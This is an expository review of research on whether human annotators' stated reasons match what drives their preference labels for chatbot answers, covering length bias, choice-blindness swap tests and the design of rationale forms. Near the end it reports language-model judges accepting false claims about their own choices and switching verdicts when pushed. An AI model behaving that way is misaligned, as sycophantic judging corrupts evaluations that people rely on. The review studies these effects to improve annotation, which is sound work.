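The annotator is the same in all three rows. A manager who checked the labels in the bottom row would find that they mostly fit the stated criteria, and might conclude that the annotator was judging accuracy. But a reward model trained on these labels could learn to reward length. The error would show up only later, when the chatbot had learned to write longer answers that were no more accurate, and the correlation between length and accuracy that hid the problem had disappeared.

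Correlated cues also make the captured weights less certain, because fewer pairs separate one cue from the other. In an ordinary regression, if two cues have a correlation of 0.6, a researcher needs about 56% more labels to estimate their weights equally precisely. With a correlation of 0.9, the researcher needs more than five times as many. Choosing the pairs deliberately, and including plenty in which the more accurate response is the shorter one, usually costs less than paying for the extra labels.

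### Stated weights in judgement research

Psychologists had compared stated and captured weights for years before anyone trained a reward model. *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing* (Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1971) reviewed a field that had produced several hundred studies of how people use information in judgements. According to John and Edwards, the literature of that time suggested that stated weights were usually poor, a view that Nisbett and Wilson later repeated. John and Edwards thought that newer research had not supported this view.

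Their own experiments avoided a basic difficulty of policy capturing, which is that nobody knows a judge's true weights. They taught people a policy and then checked whether they could report it. Nine students saw 100 imaginary diamonds, each with scores from 0 to 10 for cut, colour, clarity and carats. They guessed the price of each diamond and then learned the correct one, which came from the formula

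$$\text{price} = 200\,\text{cut} + 50\,\text{colour} + 100\,\text{clarity} + 400\,\text{carats} + 500,$$

plus some random error. Afterwards they ranked the four attributes and gave them ratio weights. Prices calculated from these stated weights had a median correlation of 0.94 with prices calculated from the true ones, whichever method the students used. Weights captured from the students' guesses did slightly better, at 0.97. Counting all four attributes equally would have given about 0.76.

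This is good evidence that people can learn weights and report them, though not everyone does. Three of the nine had clearly learned the formula, since their guesses followed it, but the weights they stated did not fit those guesses. All three put cut first, although carats counted for twice as much. John and Edwards suggested that the three might have been repeating a common belief about real diamonds, which is the kind of borrowed theory Nisbett and Wilson described.

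In a second experiment, John and Edwards changed the correlations between attributes. Four students saw diamonds whose colour and clarity scores had a correlation of 0.86. Every way of obtaining their weights, stated or captured, produced prices that matched the true formula almost perfectly, with medians from 0.94 to 1.00. Another four saw diamonds with two strong negative correlations. Their weights matched the formula less well, with large differences between individuals, and also predicted their own guesses less well. The first group may not have had better insight than the second, because with a strong positive correlation even poor weights give good predictions. John and Edwards made the same criticism of an experiment Schmitt published in 1978, in which stated weights had performed as well as captured ones. An ordinary regression on the first group's prices even gave clarity a negative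 weight, although clarity raised the price in the true formula. John and Edwards had to use ridge regression, a variant that limits extreme weights, to get a sensible answer.

Asking people to state weights may also underestimate what they know. Reilly and Doherty also tested recognition, in a 1989 study and in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992). They asked judges to pick out their own captured policy from other people's, and judges who had stated their weights poorly could often do so. Like Polanyi's witness, these judges had some access to their criteria but could not express them well. However, recognition is a less demanding test, because someone who knows only that they care unusually strongly about one cue may be able to rule out every policy but their own.

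Recognition tests need a control. Harries et al. (2000), in *Measuring doctors' self-insight into their treatment decisions*, asked 32 British family doctors to identify their own prescribing policies in sets that also contained their colleagues'. The doctors were no better at identifying the policies they had stated themselves than the ones the researchers had inferred statistically, although both were shown in the same format. A doctor who fails to recognise an inferred policy may therefore have trouble with the format. A project that tries this with annotators should include each annotator's stated weights among the options as a control.

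*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) compares how important people said features were in their moral decisions with how important those features were in models fitted to their responses. The gap was larger for people who relied on very few features, probably because they still named several others as relevant. People who used many features also reported many, so their accounts were closer to the models. Such overreporting could be common, since around half the participants in the studies by Morris and colleagues chose homes based on a single attribute. An annotator who decides almost entirely on correctness may still tick clarity, tone and completeness because all of them seem important. Asking for a ranking limits this error, because at most one attribute can come first. Rankings may lose little information, since they predicted the diamond students' guesses about as well as ratio weights did.

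### What people reward in chatbot answers

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares people's stated priorities with their ratings of chatbot answers. It uses PRISM, a public dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues collected from crowdworkers in late 2023. Participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how important it was to them that an AI model have certain attributes. The analysis covers seven of these: being factual and informative, being helpful and relevant, being well written, being safe, being creative, summarising several viewpoints, and reflecting the participant's own values. Participants then held a median of six conversations. At the start of each, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The dataset contains 29,347 of these opening answers from 21 models, rated by 1,396 people.

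Most people rated most of the attributes as important. The average score was 89.6 for helpfulness and 88.7 for factuality, and 33 people gave all seven attributes the same score. Chen and colleagues therefore converted each person's scores into relative priorities by subtracting that person's average and dividing by the spread of their scores.

They then measured twelve features in the text of each answer. Seven were stand-ins for the attributes in the survey. For example, they counted numbers and capitalised words for factuality, and phrases such as "consult a" or "please be careful" for safety. The other five, which the survey didn't ask about, were length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, phrases that praise or validate the user, and refusals or disclaimers. They used a regression to estimate how strongly each feature was associated with higher ratings among answers to the same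 prompt, controlling for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen.

Length had the largest weight. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others got 5.56 more points, all else equal. Relevance to the prompt was next, at 3.69, followed by a penalty of 2.14 for refusals and disclaimers. Lists and headings added 1.93 points, while phrases expressing caution had almost no effect. The five features missing from the survey explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven stand-ins did.

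These are associations, and longer answers may have contained more of what people wanted. The median answer was 57 words, short by today's standards, so many may have been too brief. Later in each conversation, participants compared two answers from the same model, which removes most differences in quality between models. Length still added 1.84 points in those comparisons.

Chen and colleagues next tested whether people's stated priorities matched what they rewarded. Someone who cares about factuality more than about other things should give more credit for it than someone who doesn't. The text stand-ins showed almost no such pattern. Averaged over the seven attributes, a one-standard-deviation increase in priority was associated with only 0.09 more rating points for the matching feature, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Helpfulness was a partial exception, since people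 who rated it as more important gave somewhat more weight to relevance.

The result changed when Chen and colleagues measured the attributes by how other people perceived them. After each conversation, participants had rated their chosen answer on the same seven attributes. The team averaged these ratings for each model across a random half of the participants, then used the resulting profiles to predict ratings in the other half. Estimated separately, the profiles had an effect of 0.93 points. When the team analyzed the profiles and the text stand-ins together, the effect was 0.85 for the profiles and zero for the stand-ins. A third measure, which combined all twelve text features to predict people's perceptions, had an effect of 0.33, between the other two but not reliably different from either.

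People favoured models that were strong on the particular things they said they cared about, not just models that were better overall. Models that seem factual usually also seem helpful and well written, and the profiles for different attributes had an average correlation of 0.92 across the 21 models. But when Chen and colleagues matched each priority with the profile for the wrong attribute, the effect vanished, averaging −0.06. Some of the effect also remained, at 0.29 points, after they removed general quality. The effect was small compared with that of length, and tiny compared with the typical 52-point gap between a participant's ratings of the best and worst answers in a conversation.

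### Poor insight or poor measurement

Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, explains why a weak match between stated and captured weights does not by itself show that people don't know their own criteria. Researchers try to recover a person's policy in two ways, by fitting a statistical model to the person's judgements and by asking the person to describe the policy. A fault in either can cause a mismatch, so both have to be good enough to capture the process that produced the judgements.

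Chen and colleagues had direct evidence of a fault in their statistical measures. The count of numbers and capitalised words had almost no relationship with how factual people found an answer, and caution phrases had no relationship with how safe they found it. But people found longer answers more factual, and answers with more lists and headings more helpful.

A poor measure of a criterion can make an annotator's correct account of their judgments look wrong. Suppose an annotator always prefers the response that seems more accurate, and says so. A researcher measures accuracy by counting numbers and names, but this count correlates at only 0.1 with how accurate the responses seem to the annotator, while length correlates at 0.5. If the count and length are uncorrelated, a regression will give "accuracy" a standardized weight of 0.1 and length a weight of 0.5. The annotator will seem to reward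 length while claiming to value accuracy, even though they described their criterion correctly.

As with the stocking shoppers, though, this defence of the annotator does not make the labels safe to use. Length still influences the annotator's choices by affecting which response seems accurate, and a reward model trained on the labels would learn to give longer responses higher scores.

Chen and colleagues also did not show that bad measurement explains the whole mismatch. Their profiles average over many raters, which removes random error and may account for part of their advantage over the text measures, rather than a closer fit with what people perceive. The profiles also draw only on answers that participants had chosen. The combined text measure, which was meant to reproduce people's perceptions, predicted them poorly. To separate the explanations, the team proposes an experiment in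 which independent judges assess the attributes and researchers vary concrete properties such as length. An annotation project could do a small version by having experts score accuracy without seeing the labels. If annotators' priorities match the experts' scores but not the word-based measure, that measure was at fault. If they match neither, poor insight becomes more likely, though annotators may also misjudge accuracy.

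### Requests and reasons

Chen and colleagues learned more about how participants weighted length from their written feedback than from their stated priorities. Participants could comment in their own words after each conversation, and the team used a set of rules to identify requests for shorter or longer answers. By this measure, 24% of participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer, and 7% asked at least once for a shorter one. Those who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. This held even when the team used only requests from earlier conversations. By contrast, participants' relative priorities among the seven attributes did not detectably help predict the weight they gave length.

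When annotators say they want a shorter answer, they are describing length, the same property the researcher measures. An annotator who says they value "informative" answers could want two paragraphs or ten. Researchers who want to know how annotators treat length should therefore ask about length.

The evidence has some weaknesses. The rules caught only about a fifth of the requests that an independent reader identified, and roughly a quarter of what they flagged was not a request. Requests made in a conversation also had no detectable relationship with the weight on length in that conversation, where we would expect the link to be strongest if people were describing what they had just rewarded. The requests may reflect a general taste that only becomes visible over several conversations.

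Participants also rated how much each attribute had mattered in choosing their preferred answer. These reasons are the closest thing in PRISM to the rationales that annotation projects collect. They were only weakly associated with the measured features, at 0.03 for the matching text feature and 0.045 for length, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect relationship. Their association with the participant's rating of the answer on the same attribute was much stronger, at 0.55. Someone who gave creativity as a reason had usually rated the answer highly for creativity, and their ratings on the other attributes did little to help predict that reason.

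The agreement between the two sets of ratings may mean that people report faithfully what they perceived. However, participants gave both sets on the same occasion, after the whole conversation, in response to questions that began "This response..." and "I chose this response...". Some of the agreement could come from this similar wording or from an overall preference for the answer, as in the experiment with the cold teacher. Whatever the explanation, an auditor who read only the reasons would not discover that length had the largest weight in the ratings. Chen and colleagues conclude that such an audit has to analyse the concrete features directly.

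### The number of labels per annotator

PRISM is large but contains only a few conversations per person, which limits what researchers can learn about individuals. Chen and colleagues found that participants differed consistently in how much they rewarded length, but their estimates for individual participants were barely reproducible. When they split each participant's conversations into two random halves and estimated the weights from each, the average correlation between the halves was 0.02.

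That figure could be this low even if people had stable criteria, because six conversations were too few to recover an individual's weights. When the team simulated participants whose stable differences were as large as the ones it had estimated, the correlation for length was still only 0.04. Participants' stated reasons were far more consistent, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76 between halves. This shows only that people give similar answers when asked the same question again. It doesn't make the reasons more trustworthy than the captured weights, because someone who always cites helpfulness will be perfectly consistent whether or not helpfulness determines their ratings.

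With so little data per person, personal information barely improved prediction. A model with the same weights for everyone ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. Adding people's stated priorities brought no detectable improvement, and adding their comments about length and formatting from other conversations raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. A better model of the whole group, with no personal information, raised it by 1.11 points.

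Chen and colleagues cite two other studies with similar results. For PRISM-X (2026), Kirk and colleagues went back to 530 of the original participants two years later and found that training a model on one person's preferences was only slightly better than training it on everyone's. LiteraryTaste (2025), by John Joon Young Chung and colleagues, recorded the reading preferences of 60 people and then had each person choose one text from each of 100 pairs of creative texts. Their stated preferences were of limited use in modelling their choices, so having too few choices per person cannot be the only reason stated preferences predict poorly.

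The experiments that recovered individual weights, by John and Edwards and by Morris and colleagues, collected 100 judgements from each person. Annotators who work on a project for weeks will easily label that many pairs, but usually on whatever prompts come up, with cues that are correlated and hard to measure. To estimate each annotator's weights, a project could set aside about 100 pairs in which accuracy, clarity and length often favour different responses, and give the same set to everyone.

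## Testing whether a written reason belongs to the choice

Estimating an annotator's weights takes about a hundred labels per person. A project can use only a few labels for a cruder check of whether annotators would write an equally good reason for a response they had rejected. This check, called a swap test, comes from research on choice blindness. A person picks one of two options, then the researcher secretly presents the rejected option as the one they picked and asks why they picked it. Some people object. Others give a reason that fits only the option they chose. Others give a reason that fits only the rejected option, so it cannot be what produced their choice.

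Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) introduced the test in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, using photographs of women's faces. They showed 120 people 15 pairs each and asked them to point to the more attractive face. For three of the pairs, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the opposite face behind each photograph, and used a card trick to slide the face the participant had not chosen across the table. The participant picked up that photograph and explained the choice while looking at it.

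Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including those they reported in interviews afterwards, the figure was no more than 26%. They noticed somewhat more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made surprisingly little difference.

Raters who did not know which reasons followed a swap found those reasons just as detailed, emotional and confident as the ones people gave for their real choices. A reviewer therefore cannot use detail or confidence to pick out the reasons that belong to real choices. Some reasons given after a swap fitted only the face the person had not chosen. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they liked her dark hair. Others fitted only the face the person had chosen, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. Johansson and colleagues mention a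 more radical reading, on which people confabulate about their real choices too. The experiment does not establish this, because accurate and mistaken reasons can sound equally confident.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the test on moral opinions because few people care much which of two strangers is more attractive. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. Some people got general principles, and others got issues then in the Swedish news, such as government surveillance of email. When participants folded the page over the clipboard, a strip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions underneath. Someone who had strongly agreed that surveillance should be forbidden would then see the same rating beside a statement that it should be permitted.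 The experimenter asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which were now reversed.

Participants corrected 34% of the reversed principles and 49% of the reversed issues on the spot, usually assuming that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Adding the reversals they later claimed to have noticed brought the totals to 44% and 50%. More than half (53%) argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People with stronger opinions corrected more reversals, but they still missed 31% when they had chosen 1 or 9, the ends of the scale.

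### The swap test on chatbot answers

Wu (2026) applied the test to preference labelling in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. The answers were between 50 and 500 characters long. After half of the choices, participants had to write a reason on a new page, which showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." On four of the 20 trials, it was the answer they had rejected. The page did not show the other answer or indicate whether this one had been A or B.

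Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. An objection counted only if the participant said the answer shown was not the one they had chosen, and complaints about the answer's quality did not count. Language models then sorted the 200 reasons by which answer each one drew on, and Wu checked the results by hand.

| What the participant wrote | Trials | Share | Example |
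|---|---|---|---|
| An objection to the swap | 18 | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| A reason that follows the original choice | 69 | 34.5% | Praise for detail about Columbus's aims, found only in the chosen answer |
| A reason that follows the swapped text | 42 | 21% | Praise for a clear list of steps, found only in the rejected answer |
| A reason too vague to trace | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

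In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose an answer that connected the name with Venus, which shines brightly in the morning sky. The next page showed the answer the participant had just rejected, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet and as the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised this answer as "specific and accurate" and cited the false claim about brightness.

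More often, the reason followed the original choice, which was no longer on the screen. This was true of 69 (62%) of the 111 undetected reasons that could be traced to one answer. Those participants must have remembered something about the answer they had picked. The other 38% drew on the text in front of them. For a project that collects reasons, this split is more informative than the 91%, which measures only failure to object.

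Both figures are rough. Wu gives a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 94% for undetected swaps, but that interval is too narrow because it treats the 200 trials as independent, when all 18 objections came from 11 of the 50 participants. The sorting is also uncertain, because a phrase like "more detail" can seem to match one answer by chance.

### Why people let a swap pass

A person who fails to object to a swap may have forgotten what they chose. Wu's participants had to compare the answer on the page with their memory of two short texts. Wu acknowledges that professional annotation tools often keep both responses on screen, so the detection rate with those tools could be quite different. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people detected 33% of swaps without an interview and 80%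 after an interviewer had guided them through recalling their choice.

People may also judge what they chose by where they clicked. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) had 80 people choose between faces, with a button on every trial reading "I actually prefer the other face." People still accepted 77% of ordinary swaps, and they pressed the button only 1.6% of the time when nothing had changed. In another condition, the program dragged the cursor to the wrong card but then revealed the face the person had wanted, and people rejected that face 59% of the time. Wu's participants had clicked where they meant to, so they had no reason to suspect from the click that the next page was wrong.

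Trust also affects whether people report a swap, and by default they seem to assume that the page is right. Marchant and colleagues interrupted students partway through a swap test with a fake Windows error. An actor posing as a researcher then fixed it, either confidently or while admitting that he lacked the skills. On the next swap, 44% of the students who had met the unskilled researcher pressed a button to say they had chosen the other card, compared with 11% of those who had met the confident one. The difference had faded by the last swap. In an online version with 442 Prolific participants, a welcome message that made the team sound inexperienced also increased reports of the first swap. It slightly increased false alarms on ordinary trials too, so part of the effect may be a greater readiness to complain.

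Some of Wu's participants may also have had only a weak preference between the two answers. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs, where chance would give 50%, which suggests that many pairs were close calls. Someone who barely preferred one answer could find good things to say about the other without having poor insight into their own choice. Wu reports no confidence ratings for these participants, so we can't tell whether most of the missed swaps involved weak preferences.

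### People who notice and do not say so

Others notice the swap and keep quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues looked for this covert detection by measuring people's pupils, which widen with surprise, and by testing their memory afterwards. In their first experiment, 41 people made 30 choices between colour photographs, and the program made a swap in eight of them. Participants reported 56% of the swaps immediately. Later, the researchers explained the trick and asked them to mark the swapped pairs on a sheet showing all 30. Participants marked 83% of the swaps they had not reported earlier and only about 3% of the ordinary pairs. Their pupils had widened both at swaps they reported and at swaps they did not.

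Of the ten participants who had never objected, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for the picture they were shown. Someone who knows the picture is wrong and explains it anyway is following the form's instructions rather than confabulating.

A second experiment, with black-and-white faces like those in the original study, gave a less clear result. The 23 participants reported 60% of swaps immediately but later identified only 29% of the ones they had let pass. They may have missed most of those swaps, but the memory test also missed many that people did notice, since participants identified only 53% of the swaps they had reported out loud. With the photographs, the test could instead overcount detection, because a participant might look at a pair afterwards and work out which picture they would have picked. Eight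 swaps in 30 trials also gave people many chances to become suspicious. I think Grassi and colleagues have shown that covert detection is common, but not what share of the swaps in earlier studies it explains.

Some participants in Wu's experiment probably also noticed the swap but stayed silent, since nine who never objected described it in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu argues that this makes no difference in practice, because an annotator who stays silent corrupts the training data just as much as one who noticed nothing. That would be true if annotation tools swapped choices, but in ordinary work the tool saves the label when the annotator clicks, and nobody replaces it. The 91% is therefore not an error rate for labels, nor is it the share of flipped labels in Wu's separate experiment on training reward models with corrupted data. It does suggest that if a software bug attached the reason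 form to the wrong response, few annotators would complain.

Written reasons are hard to interpret unless we know whether an annotator who defended an answer they didn't choose noticed the error. An annotator who noticed but said nothing may still be able to explain their real choices, and needs an easy way to object. If the annotator didn't notice and sincerely adopted reasons from whatever was on the screen, they may do the same after an ordinary choice, and a button for objecting won't help.

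### Running the test in an annotation project

A project can separate these explanations by changing the design. It should save each real label before the swap and keep reasons written about swapped responses out of its training data. The two responses in a pair should differ in content that a reader can point to, such as a date or a list of steps, so that the project can trace each reason to one of them. Each annotator should see only one or two swaps, because people who catch one start looking for more. For this reason, Johansson and colleagues recalculated their detection rates without the trials that followed a participant's first detection. With so few swaps per annotator, the project needs to test many annotators to get precise results.

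Every reason form should have a button for "I chose the other response", even on trials without a swap. Objecting then takes no more effort than inventing a reason, and presses on trials without a swap give the false-alarm rate. Annotators should also rate their confidence before they see the form, so the project can analyse close calls separately. To test the effect of memory, half the annotators could see only the response they supposedly chose, while the other half see both responses with that one highlighted. If only the first group misses the swaps, the project can solve much of the problem by keeping both responses on screen.

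People who don't know which response the annotator chose should then match each reason to one of the two responses, or mark it as too vague. They should do the same for ordinary trials, where the right match is known, to find out how often they get it wrong. If they assign a fraction $e$ of traceable reasons to the wrong response, and a fraction $o$ of the traceable reasons on swapped trials appear to follow the swapped text, the corrected fraction is

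$$t = \frac{o - e}{1 - 2e}.$$

In Wu's data, $o$ was 38%. A 10% error rate would lower it to about 35%, and a 20% error rate would lower it to about 30%.

The test deceives people, so the project has to explain it to them afterwards. The interview can also collect evidence if its questions come in the right order. Johansson and colleagues first asked what people thought of the experiment and whether anything had seemed odd, and only later described the swaps. If they had stopped before describing the swaps, they would have recorded only one further detection. After describing the swaps, a project could ask annotators to mark the swapped pairs, and ask anyone who had noticed why they said nothing. Wu gave participants a full written explanation, paid them regardless of what they had done, and let them withdraw their data. Annotators with a continuing job have more to lose than volunteers,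 so a project should also promise that the results will not affect their pay or ratings. Missing one or two swaps is not evidence of carelessness. Among Johansson's participants who had noticed nothing, 84% believed that they would have caught such a swap.

It is also safer not to ask the same annotators to label the swapped pairs again. In the experiment by Vogel and colleagues, people steered to the wrong card were less likely to pick their original favourite later. The ordinary swap had no clear effect of this kind in that experiment, but Wu cites earlier studies in which ordinary swaps shifted later choices.

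If confident annotators who can see both responses and have a button for objecting still take most of their traceable reasons from the swapped text, the project should stop treating written reasons as evidence of what determined the labels. The reasons may still be accurate comments on a response. If most reasons are vague on both swapped and ordinary trials, the form is collecting very little information, and the test cannot show where the reasons come from.

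The swap test can show that a reason is about the response the annotator chose, but even a good result doesn't show that the reason influenced the choice. For example, an annotator who rewards length but cites accuracy may remember each response perfectly and object to every swap.

### Language models as judges

Many projects now use language models to compare responses, and Wu ran a similar test on fifteen of them, using 200 pairs from the same dataset. Each model chose a response and gave its reasons. Wu then calmly thanked the model for preferring the other response and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%. The test was easier than the human one because the model's original answer was still in the conversation.

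Wu then had the models give only a label at the start, with no reasoning. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, most of all in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu's abstract describes a surge from near zero to over 50% as if it were the general result, but six models still corrected the claim almost every time.

Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When the message described the model's choice correctly but said the other response was much better and told the model to reconsider, the median model switched to the other response 91.4% of the time. The fifteen models are now well behind the best ones, so these rates may not apply to current judges. A project can run the same check on its own judge in an afternoon. Starting each trial in a new conversation keeps earlier trials from influencing the judge, whereas human annotators can grow suspicious over repeated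 trials.

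## Choosing how to ask for reasons

Anyone who collects reasons has to decide whether annotators will highlight words, write sentences, tick boxes or rate attributes, and whether they will do this before or after labelling. These decisions affect what annotators report, how long the work takes and sometimes which label they give.

### Highlighted words

In highlighting, annotators mark the parts of a text that support their label. Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Why*, tested how much the instructions and interface affect what annotators select. They had 332 people label the same ten film reviews as positive or negative and then, on the next screen, select the words that supported the label. The instructions and interface varied by group.

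People agreed almost completely on the labels but much less on which words to highlight. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. It was 1.0 for the labels on six of the reviews and at least 0.8 on the other four, but only about 0.3 for the highlights. Even among people with the same instructions and interface, a quarter highlighted less than 9% of the words and another quarter highlighted more than 18%.

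The low score probably exaggerates how much people disagreed about their reasons. Sullivan and colleagues compared three groups on the phrase "worst movie I have seen" from one review. Everyone marked "worst", but they differed over how much of the rest to include. Someone who marks one word and someone who marks all five may have the same reason, yet they disagree on four words. Highlights were also stable when pooled across many people. When the team counted how many of 18 people had marked each word, the counts were nearly the same whatever the instructions, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.95. With three people per group, the correlations were only about 0.6. Projects typically assign three annotators to an item, and their highlights are therefore a poor guide to what a larger group would mark.

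Rewording the instructions had little effect on what people highlighted, but a small change to the interface had a large effect. When people could drag the cursor across a phrase, the median participant selected 14.2% of the words. When they had to click each word separately, the median was 5.7%, although the instructions were the same and they could click as many words as they liked. Half of those who could drag marked the whole of "worst movie I have seen", compared with three of the 18 who had to click. A researcher who saw only the highlights might conclude that the people who clicked had judged the films by isolated words and those who dragged had judged them by complete thoughts.

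Some reasons are hard to highlight. When Sullivan and colleagues also asked for evidence against the chosen label, more than 70% of people in two groups marked the same word for both sides at least once. In "not very interesting", for example, "interesting" can count as praise or as part of a complaint. Missing content is a bigger problem. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020), online workers judged whether web pages were relevant to a search and pasted in two or three sentences from the page as support. One good passage is enough to show that a page is relevant, but it can't show that the rest of a page is irrelevant. Some workers who had chosen "not relevant" wrote "N/A". An annotator who rejects a chatbot's answer because it leaves out a safety warning has the same difficulty.

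One advantage of highlights is that a computer can compare them. When Kutlu and colleagues discarded judgements whose excerpts resembled nobody else's, the accuracy of a majority vote among five workers rose from 92% to 96%. But in a follow-up study by some of the same researchers, this filtering reduced accuracy. The team had expected workers paid by the task to take excerpts from near the top of the page, so excerpts may match partly because workers were saving time in the same way. An unusual highlight is therefore a weak reason to discard a label.

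### Free text

Free-text explanations can reveal criteria that nobody running the project had thought of. In another version of their task, Kutlu and colleagues had a second worker review the first one's judgement and explain their own in writing. For a search about adopting a dog, the first worker had marked a rescue organisation's website as definitely relevant. The reviewer lowered this to probably relevant because the site was Australian and the searcher seemed likely to be American. The search description called for the names and locations of rescue organisations but did not specify a country or region, although this matters to someone who wants a dog. The reviewer could not have explained this by highlighting text, and a checklist written beforehand would probably not have included it.

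The drawback of free text is that annotators can write almost anything. Kutlu and colleagues chose excerpts for their main task partly because free text attracts irrelevant comments that are hard to check. In Wu's swap test, more than a third of the written reasons were too vague to match to either response.

What people write also depends on whether they score one response or compare two. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had one group of annotators score single responses from 1 to 7 and another group compare the same responses in pairs. The scores and the comparisons disagreed on about 59% of 500 pairs. In most of these cases, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The two methods picked opposite winners for only 14% of the pairs. Some of the disagreement must also come from having different people in each group, since annotators who made the same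 comparison often disagreed too.

The explanations that Bansal and colleagues collected for 50 instructions suggest another cause. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, using the word "peeling" and following a long list of rules. Neither response contained a blank. Two of the three people who compared the responses preferred a short story about sharing an orange, and one of them called the other response boring. The people who scored each response on its own gave the story 2 out of 7 and the other response 4, mostly because the story broke so many rules. A fault that both responses share cannot decide between them, so people comparing them have less reason to mention it. A project should therefore ask about the comparison if it wants to know what decided a preference, and about each response separately if it wants a list of faults.

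Bansal and colleagues also say that one of the two methods favours dense answers more than the other, but their abstract and their discussion of this example give opposite accounts of which one. The annotators did not mention density in their explanations for this example, so it is safer to rely on what the annotators wrote.

### What a length limit leaves out

The two HelpSteer datasets show how a length limit can affect the reasons annotators give. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues gave annotators little guidance on how to write a justification. The average one was 483 characters, or about four sentences, and 53% contained the word "because". HelpSteer3-Preference set a limit of one or two sentences, and the average fell to 215 characters. Annotators also had to begin with a set sentence of about 40 characters saying which response was better and by how much, so roughly a fifth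 of the average justification repeats the label.

The HelpSteer3 team searched both sets of justifications for words associated with five qualities. Words for verbosity included "concise", "detailed" and "thorough".

| Quality | HelpSteer2 justifications that mention it | HelpSteer3 justifications that mention it | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 67.7% | 49.4% | −27% |
| Coherence | 66.5% | 49.5% | −26% |
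| Verbosity | 46.5% | 31.2% | −33% |
| Helpfulness | 39.2% | 16.5% | −58% |
| Complexity | 17.1% | 9.2% | −46% |

The justifications became 55% shorter, while mentions of correctness and coherence fell by only about a quarter. With less room, annotators seem to have kept the main considerations and dropped others. Mentions of verbosity fell from almost half of the justifications to less than a third, but annotators may still have cared about length even when they didn't mention it.

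HelpSteer3 also added programming, science and multilingual tasks, although its general tasks alone give nearly the same percentages. Its annotators were asked to explain each response's helpfulness score separately, in 50 to 250 words, and may have put their remarks about helpfulness there. Word frequencies are comparable only when they come from the same count. The HelpSteer2 paper reported correctness words in 12.9% of its justifications, but the later paper reported 67.7% for the same dataset.

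Both projects wanted text that was easier to use, partly because they also trained models on it. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, annotators were to avoid vague statements and phrases such as "I think that". This rule produces tidy sentences but also discourages annotators from saying that they were unsure or that the choice was a matter of taste.

### Checklists and attribute ratings

A checklist helps annotators who recognise a fault but would struggle to describe it, and it can cover omissions. On the HelpSteer3 form, annotators rated each response from 1 to 5 for correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness. They also ticked boxes for particular faults, including "Key information is missing". Because everyone answers the same questions, a project team can count the answers without interpreting prose.

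However, a list of qualities can provide information only about the qualities on it, and it may suggest reasons that annotators hadn't considered. Annotators may also tick qualities that didn't affect their choice, and their overall impression can alter how they rate each quality, as with the cold teacher.

Rules about consistency can make ratings look more informative than they are. The HelpSteer3 guidelines required a gap of at least two points in helpfulness for a response to be labeled "much better". If a researcher then finds that helpfulness scores predict preferences, the result partly reflects annotators following the guidelines. Ratings can also miss differences that people notice. In HelpSteer2, annotators scored both responses before choosing between them. When the two helpfulness scores were the same, annotators still preferred one response overall in 45.5% of cases, for reasons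 the helpfulness scale was too coarse to record.

### How asking for reasons changes the label

Asking for a reason can make a judgement worse. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. When students just tasted and rated the jams, their ratings had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking. The average was 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam.

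In a second experiment, students chose between college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course, much as annotators do on a detailed form. Both groups agreed less with expert opinion than students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggested that analysing reasons draws attention to poor criteria, which people then use to choose, whereas rating every attribute makes the options seem more alike.

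Experts are a debatable standard for taste, and a chatbot company may care more about what its users like. But in a related 1993 experiment, Wilson, Schooler and colleagues let students choose a poster to take home. Students who had analysed their reasons chose different kinds of poster from the others and were less happy with their choice three weeks later.

Putting something into words can also interfere with recognising it, an effect called verbal overshadowing. Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported in 1990 that 38% of people who had described a bank robber's face after watching a film of the robbery picked him out of a line-up, compared with 64% of people who had not described him. Many laboratories repeated the experiment for a report published in 2014 and found a smaller effect that depended on timing. Describing the face just before the line-up lowered correct identifications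 by 16 percentage points, while describing it straight after the film, with a delay before the line-up, lowered them by 4.

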